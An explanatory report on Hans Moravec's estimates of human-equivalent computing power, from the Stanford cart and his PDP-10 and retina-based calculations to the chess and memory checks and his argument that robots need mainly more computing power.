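# Moravec's estimate of human-equivalent computing power, and whether robots need only more of it

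## What Moravec claimed, and the terms needed to follow it

Hans Moravec is a roboticist who has argued since 1976 that robots and other artificial intelligence (AI) programs performed badly mainly because their computers were about a million times too slow. He estimated how much computing a human brain does, as a number that could be compared with the machines on sale, and used the falling price of computers to forecast when a cheap one would reach it. He called the goal human equivalence, the point at which a computer has enough speed and memory to do what a human brain does, given efficient programs. In his last estimate, the speed required is 100 trillion instructions per second. Most of the dispute is about the condition "given efficient programs", because somebody has to find those programs first.

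### The Stanford cart

Moravec, born in Austria in 1948 and raised in Canada, built his first robot at the age of ten from tin cans, batteries, lights and a motor. According to his curriculum vitae, Carnegie Mellon University's *Hans P. Moravec*, he was at Stanford University's AI laboratory from 1971 to 1980, and its director, John McCarthy, was one of his two thesis advisers. For his doctorate, he worked on a cart that Stanford's mechanical engineers had built in the early 1960s, under a NASA contract, to study how an operator on Earth might steer a rover on the Moon. In his thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980), he called the cart the "poor relation" of the laboratory's work on robot arms.

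The cart's only instrument was a television camera. The cart sent pictures by radio to a mainframe, a large computer shared by the whole laboratory, which sent back driving commands. On the obstacle courses of 1979, illustrated in Carnegie Mellon University's *Stanford Cart in 1979*, the cart stopped and slid its camera from side to side to get several views of the same scene. The program picked out a few dozen corners of objects and calculated the distance to each from how far it shifted between views, since near things shift more than far ones. It used those points to make a sparse three-dimensional map, planned a path around the obstacles, and drove the cart forward one metre before repeating the process. Moravec (1984) reported in *Robots That Rove* that each metre took about 15 minutes of computing, so a course of some 20 metres took five hours, which was also as long as the batteries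 lasted.

This was a success by the standards of the time. McCarthy (1980) wrote in a letter of recommendation that computer scientists had pursued the goal for almost 20 years and that Moravec's program was the first to reach it among ordinary objects. He added that Moravec had carefully optimised the programs to run as fast as possible, so the five hours were not due to inefficient code.

Moravec had drawn his conclusion from the delays several years before the cart finished its courses. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he wrote that the program needed several minutes of computing per picture. He often could not tell whether a change had helped until the program had processed tens of pictures, which took hours. Some improvements needed hardly any new programming. For example, the cart was then moving about two feet between pictures, and he was almost certain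 that it would do better with pictures taken at much shorter intervals. But he could not reasonably try such ideas, because they slowed the computation by another factor of 10 or 100, and a test would have run for days or weeks.

Moravec moved to Carnegie Mellon University in 1980 and directed its Mobile Robot Laboratory until 2005. By 1984 one of the laboratory's robots, Neptune, could cross a room in under an hour. He estimated that an outdoor vehicle travelling at a few kilometres per hour would need processing about 100 times faster than the mainframes he had. In 2003 he co-founded Seegrid, which makes industrial vehicles that steer by camera.

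He made the argument about computing power over and over during this career, and the versions differ. These are the main ones:

- *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976) is the first essay, written at Stanford. Moravec names computing power as the ingredient missing from AI and says that electronics could close the gap within a decade.
- *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) reworks that essay for general readers, with the cart as its example. The magazine *Analog* printed it in February 1979.
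- *Mind Children* (1988), his first book, bases the estimate on the retina of the eye and arrives at 10^13 operations per second for the brain.
- *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) is a journal article with the revised figure of 10^14 and a forecast that cheap machines will reach it in the 2020s.
- *Robot* (November 1998, though Moravec's own home page dates it 1999) is the book from the same period, and it sets the estimate beside a plan for developing robots in stages.
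- *Ripples and Puddles* (2000) is a short essay with his boldest statement that no great discoveries are needed.

### Two claims

Moravec's readers, and sometimes Moravec himself, treat two claims as one. The first is an estimate of how many instructions per second a computer would need to match the brain's work. The second is about what happens once a computer that fast exists, and whether anything important is still missing.

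Neither claim implies the other. Someone can accept 10^14 as a fair figure for the brain and still expect a machine of that speed to go unused for a century because nobody knows how to program it. It is also possible to think the figure is wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction and agree that robots are limited by computing power, since the error would only change the date when they have enough. McCarthy (1976) expressed doubt about both claims within weeks of the first essay, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*.

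Moravec gave separate dates for the hardware and the intelligence. In the 1998 article, he expected home computers to reach human-equivalent computing power before 2030. In *Rise of the Robots*, published in *Scientific American* a year later, he expected robots with computers of that speed to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050. He therefore allowed about twenty years between the two, so a fast computer without human-level intelligence does not yet show that his forecast failed.

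### How strong is the second claim?

The claim about what power achieves comes in three strengths, and evidence that supports one of them may leave the others untouched.

The weakest claim is that power is necessary, meaning that a computer far below human equivalence cannot do what a brain does. However, a slow computer with enough memory can run any program that a fast one can, if given more time. The cart did find its way around the chairs, but it took five hours. So the claim is strongest for tasks that must be done in real time, such as seeing, walking or catching, and weaker for proving a theorem. Moravec made about the same distinction. In *Ripples and Puddles* he granted that existing hardware might seem sufficient for reasoning, but thought the idea "preposterous" for sensing, because eyes and ears deliver megabytes of raw data every second. He even allowed that some very abstract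 program for humanlike intelligence might run on the personal computers of 2000, though he added that people might find it superhumanly hard to write. A program that matched human sight or movement, at human speed, on a machine with far less power than he estimated would refute the necessity claim.

A stronger claim is that computing power is the bottleneck. On this view ideas matter, but they come only as fast as computers improve, because researchers find them by experiment and experiments take too long on slow machines. Moravec's cart is the model case, since he had the ideas but lacked the computing power to test them. In the 1978 essay he predicted that with faster machines, researchers would try schemes that were then impractical, compare the results, and use them to find improvements, while better programming tools sped up the next round. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998),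 his summary of a chapter from *Robot*, he wrote that the growth of computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive.

Moravec's claim that computing power sets the pace of AI progress depends on whose computers he means. The economist Robin Hanson raised this question in March 1998, in an exchange that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998) published. If the typical researcher's machine sets the pace, Hanson observed, the field could speed up greatly by dismissing most of its researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If the largest machine available to anyone sets the pace, there is a different history to explain. Moravec's evidence fits the typical machine better, since his 1998 article tracked the power available to individual AI programs and treated computer chess, which had access to supercomputers, as an exception. The claim that computing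 power is the bottleneck would be in doubt if researchers had ample power for many years and made no progress, or if a new idea sharply improved performance on unchanged hardware.

Moravec's strongest claim is that computing power is sufficient, and he argued for it in two ways. In his essays of the 1970s he asserted that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and lacked only the machines to run them. He compared the situation to early aviation, where flight was almost impossible with a weak engine but a strong engine could make up for a bad wing: "With enough power anything will fly." By 2000 he no longer relied on solutions being known already. He argued instead that developers would build up robot minds in steps resembling the evolution of animals, with the market selecting the designs that worked. "No great intellectual leaps should be required," he wrote, because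 trial and error would work where insight failed. Besides fast processors, this search for working designs requires a large industry, well-chosen tests and decades of selection.

In this report, the quantity view combines the two stronger claims, that computing power is what is missing and that the needed programs will follow once it is available. The new-ideas view is that human-level machines require discoveries that more computing power does not supply. Many people who hold the new-ideas view still agree that computing power is necessary.

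### Units of speed and memory

An instruction is one basic step that a processor carries out, such as fetching a number from memory, adding two numbers, or jumping to another part of the program if a result is zero. A shop till needs perhaps four instructions to add an item to the bill: fetch the price, fetch the running total, add them, and store the new total.

MIPS stands for million instructions per second. A 1-MIPS till that needed four instructions per item could ring up 250,000 items a second. The PDP-10, the mainframe that Stanford and most other AI laboratories relied on in the 1970s, ran at just under 1 MIPS. The first Apple Macintosh, released in 1984, ran at about half that speed.

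Moravec's figure for the brain is the speed of the smallest general-purpose computer that could imitate everything the brain does, including the seeing and balancing that people do without effort. A brain has no MIPS rating in any other sense. This figure doesn't conflict with his estimate that a person doing sums manages less than a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction per second, because that estimate covers only arithmetic.

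A FLOP is a floating-point operation, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Multiplying a restaurant bill of 42.60 by 0.15 to find the tip is one FLOP. Instructions and FLOPs don't correspond one to one, since many instructions do no arithmetic, while a single instruction on a modern chip can trigger dozens of multiplications. A FLOP/s figure also depends on how many bits, or binary digits, the chip uses for each number, because most chips work faster with fewer bits. Converting MIPS to FLOP/s is therefore imprecise, and Moravec's changes of unit make his figures harder to convert. He measured in bits per second and in PDP-10s in the 1970s, in MIPS in *Robot*, and in "calculations" per second in *Ripples and Puddles*.

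Memory is the information a computer can hold ready for use, measured in bytes; one byte stores one letter of ordinary English text. Speed is of limited use without memory. In the 1998 article, Moravec illustrated this with successive Macintosh models that had the same half-MIPS processor. With an eighth of a megabyte, the machine seemed very fast but could run only small programs. With half a megabyte, it could run larger programs at a tolerable speed, and with four megabytes, it could run programs so large that it became unbearably slow. His rule of thumb was one megabyte for each MIPS, which lets a computer go through its whole memory in about a second. Human equivalence therefore sets a target for memory as well as speed. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that even in the early 1970s he thought the PDP-10 had far too little of both.

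### Running compute and training compute

Running compute is the computation per second that a finished system needs in order to act. When a phone turns speech into text, running compute is the computation its processor does during each second of talking. Training compute is the total computation spent on producing the system by learning or search. For the phone, this is all the computation the manufacturer's computers did beforehand on recordings of other people's voices.

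Moravec knew the difference well. His example was Sphinx II, a speech recogniser that Carnegie Mellon demonstrated in 1992. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of special circuitry, but it had first been trained automatically on hundreds of hours of speech from thousands of volunteers. Customers receive copies of such a program already trained. Moravec expected robots to be trained the same way, by factory computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those inside a robot, with the results copied into every robot sold.

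Moravec's figure of 100 trillion instructions per second covers only running compute, the computing power needed to run a humanlike program. A laboratory could own a computer that fast and still lack the means to find such a program. The claim that robots need only more computing power therefore also requires an estimate of the compute needed for that search, which Moravec's estimate of the brain does not provide.

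### Neurons, synapses and the retina

A neuron is a cell that gathers signals from other cells and, when they add up to enough, sends a brief electrical pulse along a fibre. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes its signal to another. On the usual account, a brain stores most of what it learns by changing the strength of its synapses. The retina is the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It turns light into nerve signals and detects edges and motion in the image before the optic nerve carries the result to the brain.

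The retina, though small, is important to Moravec's estimate because it was the one part of the brain whose work he could express in computer instructions. Neuroscientists understand it better than almost any other nervous tissue, and he had spent years writing programs that find edges in pictures.

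## How Moravec calculated the computing power of a brain

Moravec made his first estimates, two of which appear in the 1976 essay, by comparing a person with his laboratory's PDP-10. For one, he worked out how many PDP-10s it would take to see as fast as a person does. For the other, he compared how many different states a brain and a computer can pass through in a second. His estimate from the retina came twelve years later, in *Mind Children*, and reused much of the earlier arithmetic about vision.

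### Vision, in PDP-10s

Moravec measured the work of vision in simple operators, each an elementary calculation repeated at every point of a picture. His example subtracts the average brightness of the surrounding points from the brightness of each point, which removes broad areas of even light and leaves the edges. Nerve cells close to the retina do calculations of this kind, and he supposed that deeper layers do similar ones on the results they receive.

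Moravec treated each image as a million points because the optic nerve has about a million fibres. He judged the visual cortex, part of the brain's folded outer sheet, to be a thousand times as thick as the tissue that applies one simple operator, so it had room for a thousand operators, one behind another. He also assumed the eye processes ten images a second, and he attributed people's ability to notice faster flicker to special detectors. Applying a thousand operators to each of ten images a second means applying 10,000 operators a second, each to a million points.

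The PDP-10 was far slower. A tightly hand-written filter needed at least ten seconds for a picture of 256 by 256 points, which is about a sixteenth of a million. A million points would have taken 160 seconds, if they had fitted in the memory at all. Since the machine could run only one operator at a time, it completed 1/160 of an operator per second:

10,000 ÷ (1/160) = 1,600,000

Moravec calculated that it would take 1.6 million PDP-10s to match human vision. He then divided this figure by ten, because a program on a general-purpose computer can skip unnecessary work instead of applying every operator to every part of every picture. He did not base the factor of ten on a measurement. The result was 160,000, which he rounded down to 100,000.

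The figure of a thousand layers is the weakest part of the estimate. Moravec had tentative wiring diagrams for the early stages of some animals' visual systems, and he assumed that the cortex computes as intensively as the retina through its whole thickness. If half of that thickness did something that needed less computation, such as storing memories, the estimate would fall by nearly half.

The result also depends on how the programmer writes the filter. Moravec assumed machine language, the processor's own instructions, which runs fast but takes a long time to write. In interpreted Lisp, which AI researchers liked because programs were quick to write, the same job would need 10 to 100 times as many PDP-10s. An engineer who took the computers apart and rewired their components for the task would need far fewer, and in the 1978 version Moravec added "perhaps only one!" The estimate of 100,000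 machines could therefore fall to one or rise to ten million, even though the eye is doing the same work.

### Counting states

For a comparison that did not depend on vision, Moravec used information theory, the mathematics of measuring information. A stationary rock does little computing, he argued, because anyone can predict what it will do next. A machine that computes a great deal changes state in ways that are hard to predict. He therefore measured a machine's power by the number of states it could move to next and the time it took to move. With N equally likely next states and a move that takes t seconds, the power is

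log2 N ÷ t

in bits per second. The logarithm to base 2 is the number of yes-or-no questions that it takes to single out one possibility among N. A machine that picks one of eight next states every second has a power of three bits per second, and a machine with only one possible next state has a power of zero.

In a microsecond, a PDP-10 could carry out one of 32 (2^5) kinds of instruction on one of 16 (2^4) accumulators, which are fast stores for the numbers in use, and one of about 262,000 (2^18) memory locations. That makes 2^27 possibilities, so the machine's power is 27 bits per microsecond, or 27 million bits per second.

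Moravec called 27 million bits per second an extreme upper bound, because different sequences of instructions often have the same outcome. To correct for this, he took the case where the order of the instructions never matters. One second's worth of instructions, a million, can be arranged in 1,000,000 × 999,999 × 999,998 × ... × 1 different orders, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is 18.5 million. Subtracting this from 27 million leaves 8.5 million bits per second. He noted that a researcher rarely got even that much. Sharing the machine with other users reduced it to about a million, and a program in an interpreted language might get 10,000.

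Moravec assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not firing and able to change once per millisecond. He also assumed that the brain's computing happens in the neurons and their connections, not in some more compact chemical code. The neurons therefore have 2^40,000,000,000 possible next states. The base-2 logarithm of that number is 40 billion, which gives 40 billion bits per millisecond, or 4 × 10^13 bits per second.

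Moravec described this as about a million times the maximum power of the PDP-10, but 4 × 10^13 divided by 8.5 × 10^6 is 4.7 million, which is closer to five million. The ratio is 1.5 million only with the uncorrected 27 million bits per second, which may be what he meant by "maximum".

A bigger weakness is that he corrected the computer's figure but not the brain's. The brain's figure treats each neuron as a fair coin tossed a thousand times a second, independently of the others. Forty billion coins tossed at that rate would get the same figure, though they would compute nothing. The 1976 essay also has a more general formula, which weights each next state by its probability and so counts fewer bits for a neuron that is usually silent. If a neuron fires in one millisecond out of every hundred, for example, its state counts as about 0.08 bits instead of 1. The brain's power then falls to about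 3 × 10^12 bits per second, and the gap to a factor of under 400,000. Both would be lower still if neurons tend to fire together.

Moravec also pointed out a mismatch in his comparison, which measured the brain by its switches and the computer by its instructions. Suppose a processor contains 100,000 switching devices, each able to change state in a ten-millionth of a second. Measured the same way as the brain, it has a power of 10^12 bits per second, and the brain is only 40 times as powerful. Most of the original gap, a factor of millions, arises because the processor's switches are organised to run any program, one instruction at a time.

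Moravec also compared the energy efficiency of brains and computers. Physics sets a minimum energy for each bit that a device generates at a given temperature. Moravec calculated that a brain running on 40 watts reached about a hundred-millionth of the efficiency this limit allows. By his estimate, an ordinary logic gate of 1976 was only a hundred times less efficient than the brain, while a whole PDP-10 computer was ten billion times less efficient.

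Moravec later gave up this kind of counting. In the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), he wrote that counting neural switching events was not a very useful way to measure computation, because a system's structure hugely affects how much useful work its switching does. This objection also applies to his own figure of 4 × 10^13.

In 1978 Moravec told general readers that he had derived the factor of one million in two different ways. The two results agree only loosely, because the visual calculation reaches a million only before the tenfold reduction, and it covers only seeing. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec put the visual cortex at ten billion neurons, a tenth of the number he then assumed for the whole brain. If the rest of the brain does as much computing per neuron, the reduced visual figure implies between 1 and 1.6 million PDP-10s for the whole brain, so the two methods can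 be reconciled under that assumption. Each PDP-10 ran just under a million instructions per second, so a million of them come to about 10^12 instructions per second, the figure Moravec gave in 2004 for his 1970s estimate.

### From the retina to the whole brain

By the mid-1980s Moravec wanted a more careful calculation for *Mind Children*, and he based it on the retina alone. He estimated how many computer instructions it would take to do the retina's work, then multiplied that number by how many times larger the brain is than the retina.

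The 1998 article has the fullest account of how the retina works. Moravec wrote that it has about 100 million neurons of five kinds. Light-sensitive cells feed wide horizontal cells and narrower bipolar cells. Amacrine cells connect the bipolar cells with one another. Ganglion cells collect the results, and their million fibres form the optic nerve. Each fibre carries a signal about one patch of the image, indicating an edge (a difference in brightness across the patch) or motion (a change in brightness from one moment to the next).

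Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to make one such detection from a video picture, and the retina seems to handle about ten images a second:

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10^9 instructions per second

That is 1,000 MIPS. Moravec's essay *After Life* compares it to the power of the Cray 2, then the fastest commercial supercomputer.

Moravec's estimate of the computing needed to do a retina's work had hardly changed since 1976, and it is the most stable number in his writings. Applying one simple operator to ten images a second would have kept 1,600 PDP-10s busy, or about 1,600 MIPS. The old ten-second filter works out to about 150 instructions per point of the picture, close to the 100 he used later.

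The method also has an advantage over counting switches, because it compares two systems that do roughly the same job. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, who reviewed *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books, thought the method more sophisticated and careful than the usual comparison of transistor and neuron speeds. Coefficient Giving's *brain computation report*, a later survey of ways to estimate the brain's computation, calls this approach the functional method.

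### The scaling factor

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec multiplied the retina's 10^9 operations per second by 10,000 to get 10^13 for the brain. He repeated this result in *The Universal Robot* (1991), equating it to ten thousand Crays. In the 1998 article, he multiplied the same 10^9 by 100,000 and got 10^14.

*After Life* explains that Moravec chose 10,000 as "a compromise factor" between two ratios. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume, because the retina's neurons are smaller than average. The geometric mean of the two ratios is 10,000.

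Moravec later remembered this differently. In his 2004 note, he wrote that he had extrapolated by neuron count in the 1980s and changed to volume in the 1990s, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than those in the retina. He did change to volume in the 1990s, but his own numbers don't fit his account of the 1980s. The 1998 article gives 100 million neurons for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, a ratio of 1,000, which would have made the brain's figure 10^12. The compromise produces the published 10^13. Either way, the estimate rose tenfold because Moravec changed how he compared the sizes of the retina and the brain, while his estimate of the computing power needed for the retina's work stayed the same.

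The volume ratio is approximate. The article describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, so its volume is less than 0.05 cubic centimetres, and a brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is more than 30,000 times as large. For the ratio to be 100,000, the retina's volume would have to be 0.015 cubic centimetres, which at that thickness means an area of 0.3 square centimetres. The dimensions given are consistent with Moravec's factor but do not prove it, and a larger retina would lower the estimate for the brain in proportion.

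In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec also made the estimate by weight. He valued nerve tissue at about 50,000 MIPS per gram, so a 1,500-gram brain comes to 75 million MIPS, which he rounded to "almost 100 million". If the retina is worth 1,000 MIPS, this implies that it weighs 0.02 grams and that the scaling factor from retina to brain is 75,000. He called this step "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges". The result is close to the estimate by volume but doesn't independently confirm it, because nerve tissue is mostly water and its weight is roughly proportional to its volume.

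Moravec added there that the personal computers of 1999 were a million times too weak to do the work of a human brain. He had said the same of the PDP-10 in 1976 and, in 1991, of average computers when they had to see and move. Between 1976 and 1999, computers had become at least a hundred times faster, and his estimate for the brain had risen by a factor of a hundred, from 10^12 to 10^14. He gave a reason for each revision, so the repeated ratio may be a coincidence, but it represents a different amount of computing power in each decade.

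### Volume or neurons?

Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, objected to the scaling factor in the 1998 peer commentary. He argued that nerve tissue varies too much from place to place for volume to be a fair basis. He preferred to count neurons, and with 10^11 to 10^12 of them, the brain would have only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina. A smaller scaling factor lowers the estimate, so if he was right about neurons, Moravec's figure of 10^8 MIPS was too high. Sandberg mistakenly concluded that it might be too low by a factor of ten or a hundred.

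Moravec answered that evolution can produce two small neurons as easily as one neuron twice the size, using the same energy and materials. He therefore expected evolution to maximize the computing in each cubic millimetre, however many cells that took. He guessed that a single neuron with ten thousand synapses might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each.

This is a reasonable argument for comparing by volume, but the estimate depends heavily on it. Dividing the retina's 10^9 instructions per second by its 100 million neurons gives 10 instructions per second for each neuron. Dividing 10^14 by the brain's 100 billion neurons gives 1,000. So scaling by volume implies that the average brain neuron does a hundred times as much computation as a neuron in the retina. Larger cells with more synapses might well do that much, but Moravec could not check, because he had programs that imitated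 the retina but none that imitated these larger cells.

Moravec conceded that the retina was not typical and said he would have used another structure if he had convincing computer programs to compare it with. He thought his estimate for the brain could be too high or too low. The retina has to be thin enough to see through, and good sight matters so much to survival that evolution may have packed more computing into the retina than into other tissue, which would make the estimate too high. But it would be too low if evolution found better designs for the rest of the brain, as it may have been free to do because that tissue doesn't have to be transparent.

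In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec defended the extrapolation more simply, saying that the brain's other neurons seem to work about as hard as those of the visual system. He wrote in the same passage that most of the brain remained mysterious, so he was judging tissue whose function nobody could yet describe.

### What a program would imitate

Moravec's figure of 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron was for very efficient programs that imitate what a group of about a thousand neurons does as a whole. Each group would get a million instructions per second, or 1 MIPS. He wrote in 1998 that 1,000 instructions per second probably isn't enough to simulate a real neuron, because a neuron can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses a second.

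The computing power needed to imitate a brain depends on the size of the parts whose function the program reproduces. For the retina, Moravec chose the edge or motion detector. About a hundred retinal neurons feed each fibre of the optic nerve, and he replaced them with 100 instructions, run ten times a second. He could do this because he knew what those neurons were for. Someone who knew how the cells behaved but not what they achieved together would have to copy them one by one, which would take much more computing power. The figure of 10^14 is therefore the computing power needed to imitate a brain that somebody already understands well enough to simplify.

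Moravec used the same conversion for smaller animals. A housefly has about 100,000 neurons, so at 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, its nervous system is equivalent to 100 MIPS. The computers on Navlab, Carnegie Mellon's self-driving van, had the same power. Moravec used weight to estimate that a goldfish's 0.1-gram brain is equivalent to 5,000 MIPS.

### The chess check

In May 1997, IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match, and Moravec used the result to test his figure. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers took an average of about 16,000 instructions for each position, so an ordinary computer would have needed

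200,000,000 × 16,000 = 3.2 × 10^12 instructions per second

to keep up. Moravec rounded this to 3 million MIPS.

Deep Blue reached that speed only at chess. It had 256 special chips with circuits laid out like a chessboard, which could find all the legal moves from a position at once. On any other task it ran at about 1,000 MIPS, roughly 3,000 times slower. Both this gap and the one between instructions and switches in the PDP-10 arise because a circuit wired for one job can replace thousands of general-purpose instructions.

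Three million MIPS is about 1/30 of Moravec's figure for a human brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess at 1/30 efficiency, and concluded that the near-equal match supported the retina-based estimate. In *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), he added that hardly anyone else could match that efficiency.

But Moravec had no separate measurement of Kasparov's efficiency. He got the 1/30 by dividing Deep Blue's rating by the estimate he was testing. The same division would have given about 1/3 if he had kept his 1988 figure of 10^13, and 1/300 for a brain of 10^15. His argument gives no way to tell which of these fractions is right for a chess champion. He rated people below a millionth of a MIPS at arithmetic, so by his figures the efficiency of a 100-million-MIPS brain ranges from below 1 in 10^14 at arithmetic to about 1, by construction, at seeing.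 Chess could fall almost anywhere in that range.

Kasparov's games against Deep Blue provide a limited check on the estimates. A brain capable of 10^12 instructions per second would have only a third of Deep Blue's power, yet Kasparov played it almost level while also using some of his brain to sit upright and see the board. This counts against the estimate from the 1970s and perhaps makes 10^13 look barely enough. But it holds only if Kasparov had to do about as much computing as Deep Blue to play that well. Deep Blue, which was not designed to think like a person, searched an average of fourteen half-moves ahead, at 200 million positions a second. A player who can dismiss bad moves without examining them needs far less computation for the same strength. If Kasparov played this way, the games don't set even a lower limit on the brain's computing power.

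Moravec chose the figure for Kasparov's efficiency to fit the chess match, but he doesn't seem to have adjusted the brain's figure to suit it. *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (Moravec, 1998), a preview of a chapter from *Robot*, gives the whole derivation from the retina, with the same 100 million MIPS, and doesn't mention chess.

### The memory check

The second check compares the brain's memory with its speed. Moravec supposed that chemical adjustments allow a synapse to have a number of distinguishable states. "Lets say one byte's worth," he wrote, or 256 states. With 100 trillion synapses, the brain would then hold 10^14 bytes, or 100 million megabytes. His figure for the brain's speed is 100 million MIPS, which gives one megabyte per MIPS.

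This matches his rule of thumb for computers, whose ratio of memory to speed he thought had held throughout their history. The earliest electronic computers had a few thousand bytes of memory and did a few thousand calculations a second. For medium-sized machines of 1980, both figures were a million. They were a billion for supercomputers of 1990 and a trillion for the largest of the late 1990s. The 1976 calculation for the PDP-10 included a similar ratio. The machine's memory of 9.4 million bits, divided by its power of 8.5 million bits per second, gave 1.1 seconds.

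The memory check is more independent than the chess check, because the number of synapses does not come from the retina, and Sandberg agreed that modelling experience supported about one byte per synapse. It is still a weak test. If a synapse stores only one bit, the brain has an eighth of a megabyte per MIPS. If the brain runs at the 10^13 calculations per second given in *Mind Children*, it has ten megabytes per MIPS and would take ten seconds to go through its memory. Moravec would have had no reason to reject either result, since the machines he listed included video processors with many MIPS per megabyte and automatic data libraries with many megabytes per MIPS.

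No law makes the ratio equal to one, either. Moravec explained that computer buyers keep it there by spending the next dollar on speed or memory, whichever would help more. He suggested that they settle on about a second because people use computers at a human pace. This would explain why machines resemble the brain in this respect only if the brain's ratio is also about one, which the check was supposed to show.

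### Which number matters most?

These are Moravec's estimates side by side:

| Year | Method | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Simple operators in vision | 1,000 operators; 10 images a second; 160 seconds per operator on a PDP-10 | 1.6 million PDP-10s, cut to 100,000, for vision alone |
| 1976 | States per second | 40 billion neurons changing every millisecond; 8.5 million bits per second for a PDP-10 | 4.7 million PDP-10s, given as "about a million"; roughly 10^12 instructions per second |
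| 1988 | Retina, compromise between neurons and volume | 10^9 instructions per second × 10,000 | 10^13 instructions per second |
| 1998 | Retina, by volume | 10^9 instructions per second × 100,000 | 10^14 instructions per second |
| 1999 or later | Retina, by weight | 50,000 MIPS per gram × 1,500 grams | 7.5 × 10^13 instructions per second, rounded up to 10^14 |

The retina-based estimate multiplies its inputs together, so an error in any of them changes the answer by the same proportion. The alternatives below come from Moravec's own work, except the one for the number of images per second. That one comes from a parallel calculation in *Brain limits*, in which Ralph Merkle assumed that the retina repeats its work 100 times a second.

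| Input | Value in 1998 | Alternative | Effect on 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions per detection | 100 | 150, from the 1976 filter | 1.5 times higher |
| Images per second | 10 | 100, from Merkle | 10 times higher |
| Scaling factor | 100,000, by volume | 75,000, by weight | a quarter lower |
| Scaling factor | 100,000, by volume | 1,000, by neuron count | 100 times lower |
| Efficiency of the program | Efficient code | Interpreted Lisp | 10 to 100 times higher |

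Of the inputs that describe the brain, the scaling factor affects the estimate most. Moravec also had the least evidence for it, since he could test a program against a retina but had nothing comparable for the rest of the brain. The program's efficiency can matter just as much. Moravec excluded it by defining human equivalence in terms of efficient programs, but a robot builder whose software is 100 times slower than the best possible would need 10^16 instructions per second, even if every number about the retina is right.

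A hundredfold uncertainty worried Moravec less than it might worry a neuroscientist, because he believed in the late 1990s that computing power was doubling every year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would take about seven years.

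## The case that more computing power is enough

Moravec argued that robots need only more computing power, citing the history of flight, his own research experience, the evolution of animals, and the record of AI.

### Flight before aerodynamics

Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it, and Moravec argued in 1976 that animals show the same about intelligence. In his account, early inventors failed because their machines had too little power for their weight. His examples were Samuel Langley's steam-powered aircraft and the muscle-powered machines that people were still trying to fly in the 1970s. He wrote that with enough power, even a shingle will fly. Engineers learned the finer points of lift and turbulence later, from aeroplanes that flew badly, and within a few decades their aircraft far surpassed birds.

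Moravec thought AI researchers were working in the wrong order by looking first for economical programs that would run on small computers. He compared this to designing the perfect aeroplane from first principles. He considered it honourable science, but it was slow, and in some cases nobody had evidence that an economical program existed. He wondered where space travel would be if Robert Goddard and Wernher von Braun had looked for universal laws of rocket construction before building any rockets.

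The comparison requires a crude design that will work once somebody supplies the power, because even an infinitely fast computer in 1976 would have needed a programmer to tell it what to compute. Chess had such a design, since a program can try every move and every reply as far ahead as time allows. Moravec didn't list the other brute-force solutions that he thought were already known, and it is hard to say what the one for common sense would be.

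### Experiments and tools

Moravec expected powerful machines to help people find the missing designs. He had learned from the cart that a slow computer rules out experiments, and his 1976 essay extends the point to programming tools. A compiler translates a program into the processor's own instructions, and one that searches hard for the fastest translation needs a lot of computing power itself. With a faster machine, a researcher could write programs quickly in a convenient language and leave the tuning to the compiler. Macsyma, MIT's program for algebra and calculus, would similarly speed up the theory. Moravec expected "inefficient kludges" along the way, but he thought the process would still lead to programs as clever as any theorist could design, and sooner, because machines would do more of the work.

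Ideas still matter in this argument, since it is about how researchers come by them. It also depends on computing power that researchers can easily use. In his exchange with Hanson, Moravec recalled that robotics groups had tried to get around the shortage of power by building special computers for vision. These took about five years to become usable, by which time ordinary computers did as much for less money. In 1992 he spent a sabbatical at Thinking Machines, which made the Connection Machine, a grid of thousands of tiny processors. He tried half a dozen ways of fitting his mapping program to a version with 4,096 processors, but never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, compared with the 20 he already got from the workstation on his desk.

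### Intelligence evolved more than once

Moravec collected cases of intelligence from separate lineages, because if it had appeared only in the ancestors of humans, it might have depended on a very unlikely accident. The last common ancestor of octopuses and people was something like a hydra, a simple water animal with a net of nerves, so the two lines developed their large brains and their eyes independently. He described a film by Jacques Cousteau in which an octopus finds a lobster in a corked fishbowl. The octopus probes the bowl and retreats to its hole several times, then wraps three arms around the bowl and one around the cork, and pulls.

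The bird and mammal lineages split about 300 million years ago. Moravec wrote that crows can judge the size of a group of up to seven without counting, while people manage three or four, and that birds do their advanced learning with parts of the forebrain that mammals lack. He also described elephants that learned to stuff their bells with mud before raiding a plantation for bananas at night. Much of this evidence is anecdotal, and some of it comes from television, but the argument only requires that several kinds of brain arrived at complex behaviour by different routes.

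Moravec (1977) argued in *Intelligent Machines* that if a device were too difficult for human technology to design, nobody should expect to find it in nature either, so anything that evolved can't be impossibly hard to design. He considered evolution and human design alike because both try many possibilities, keep the best, and combine successes from different lines.

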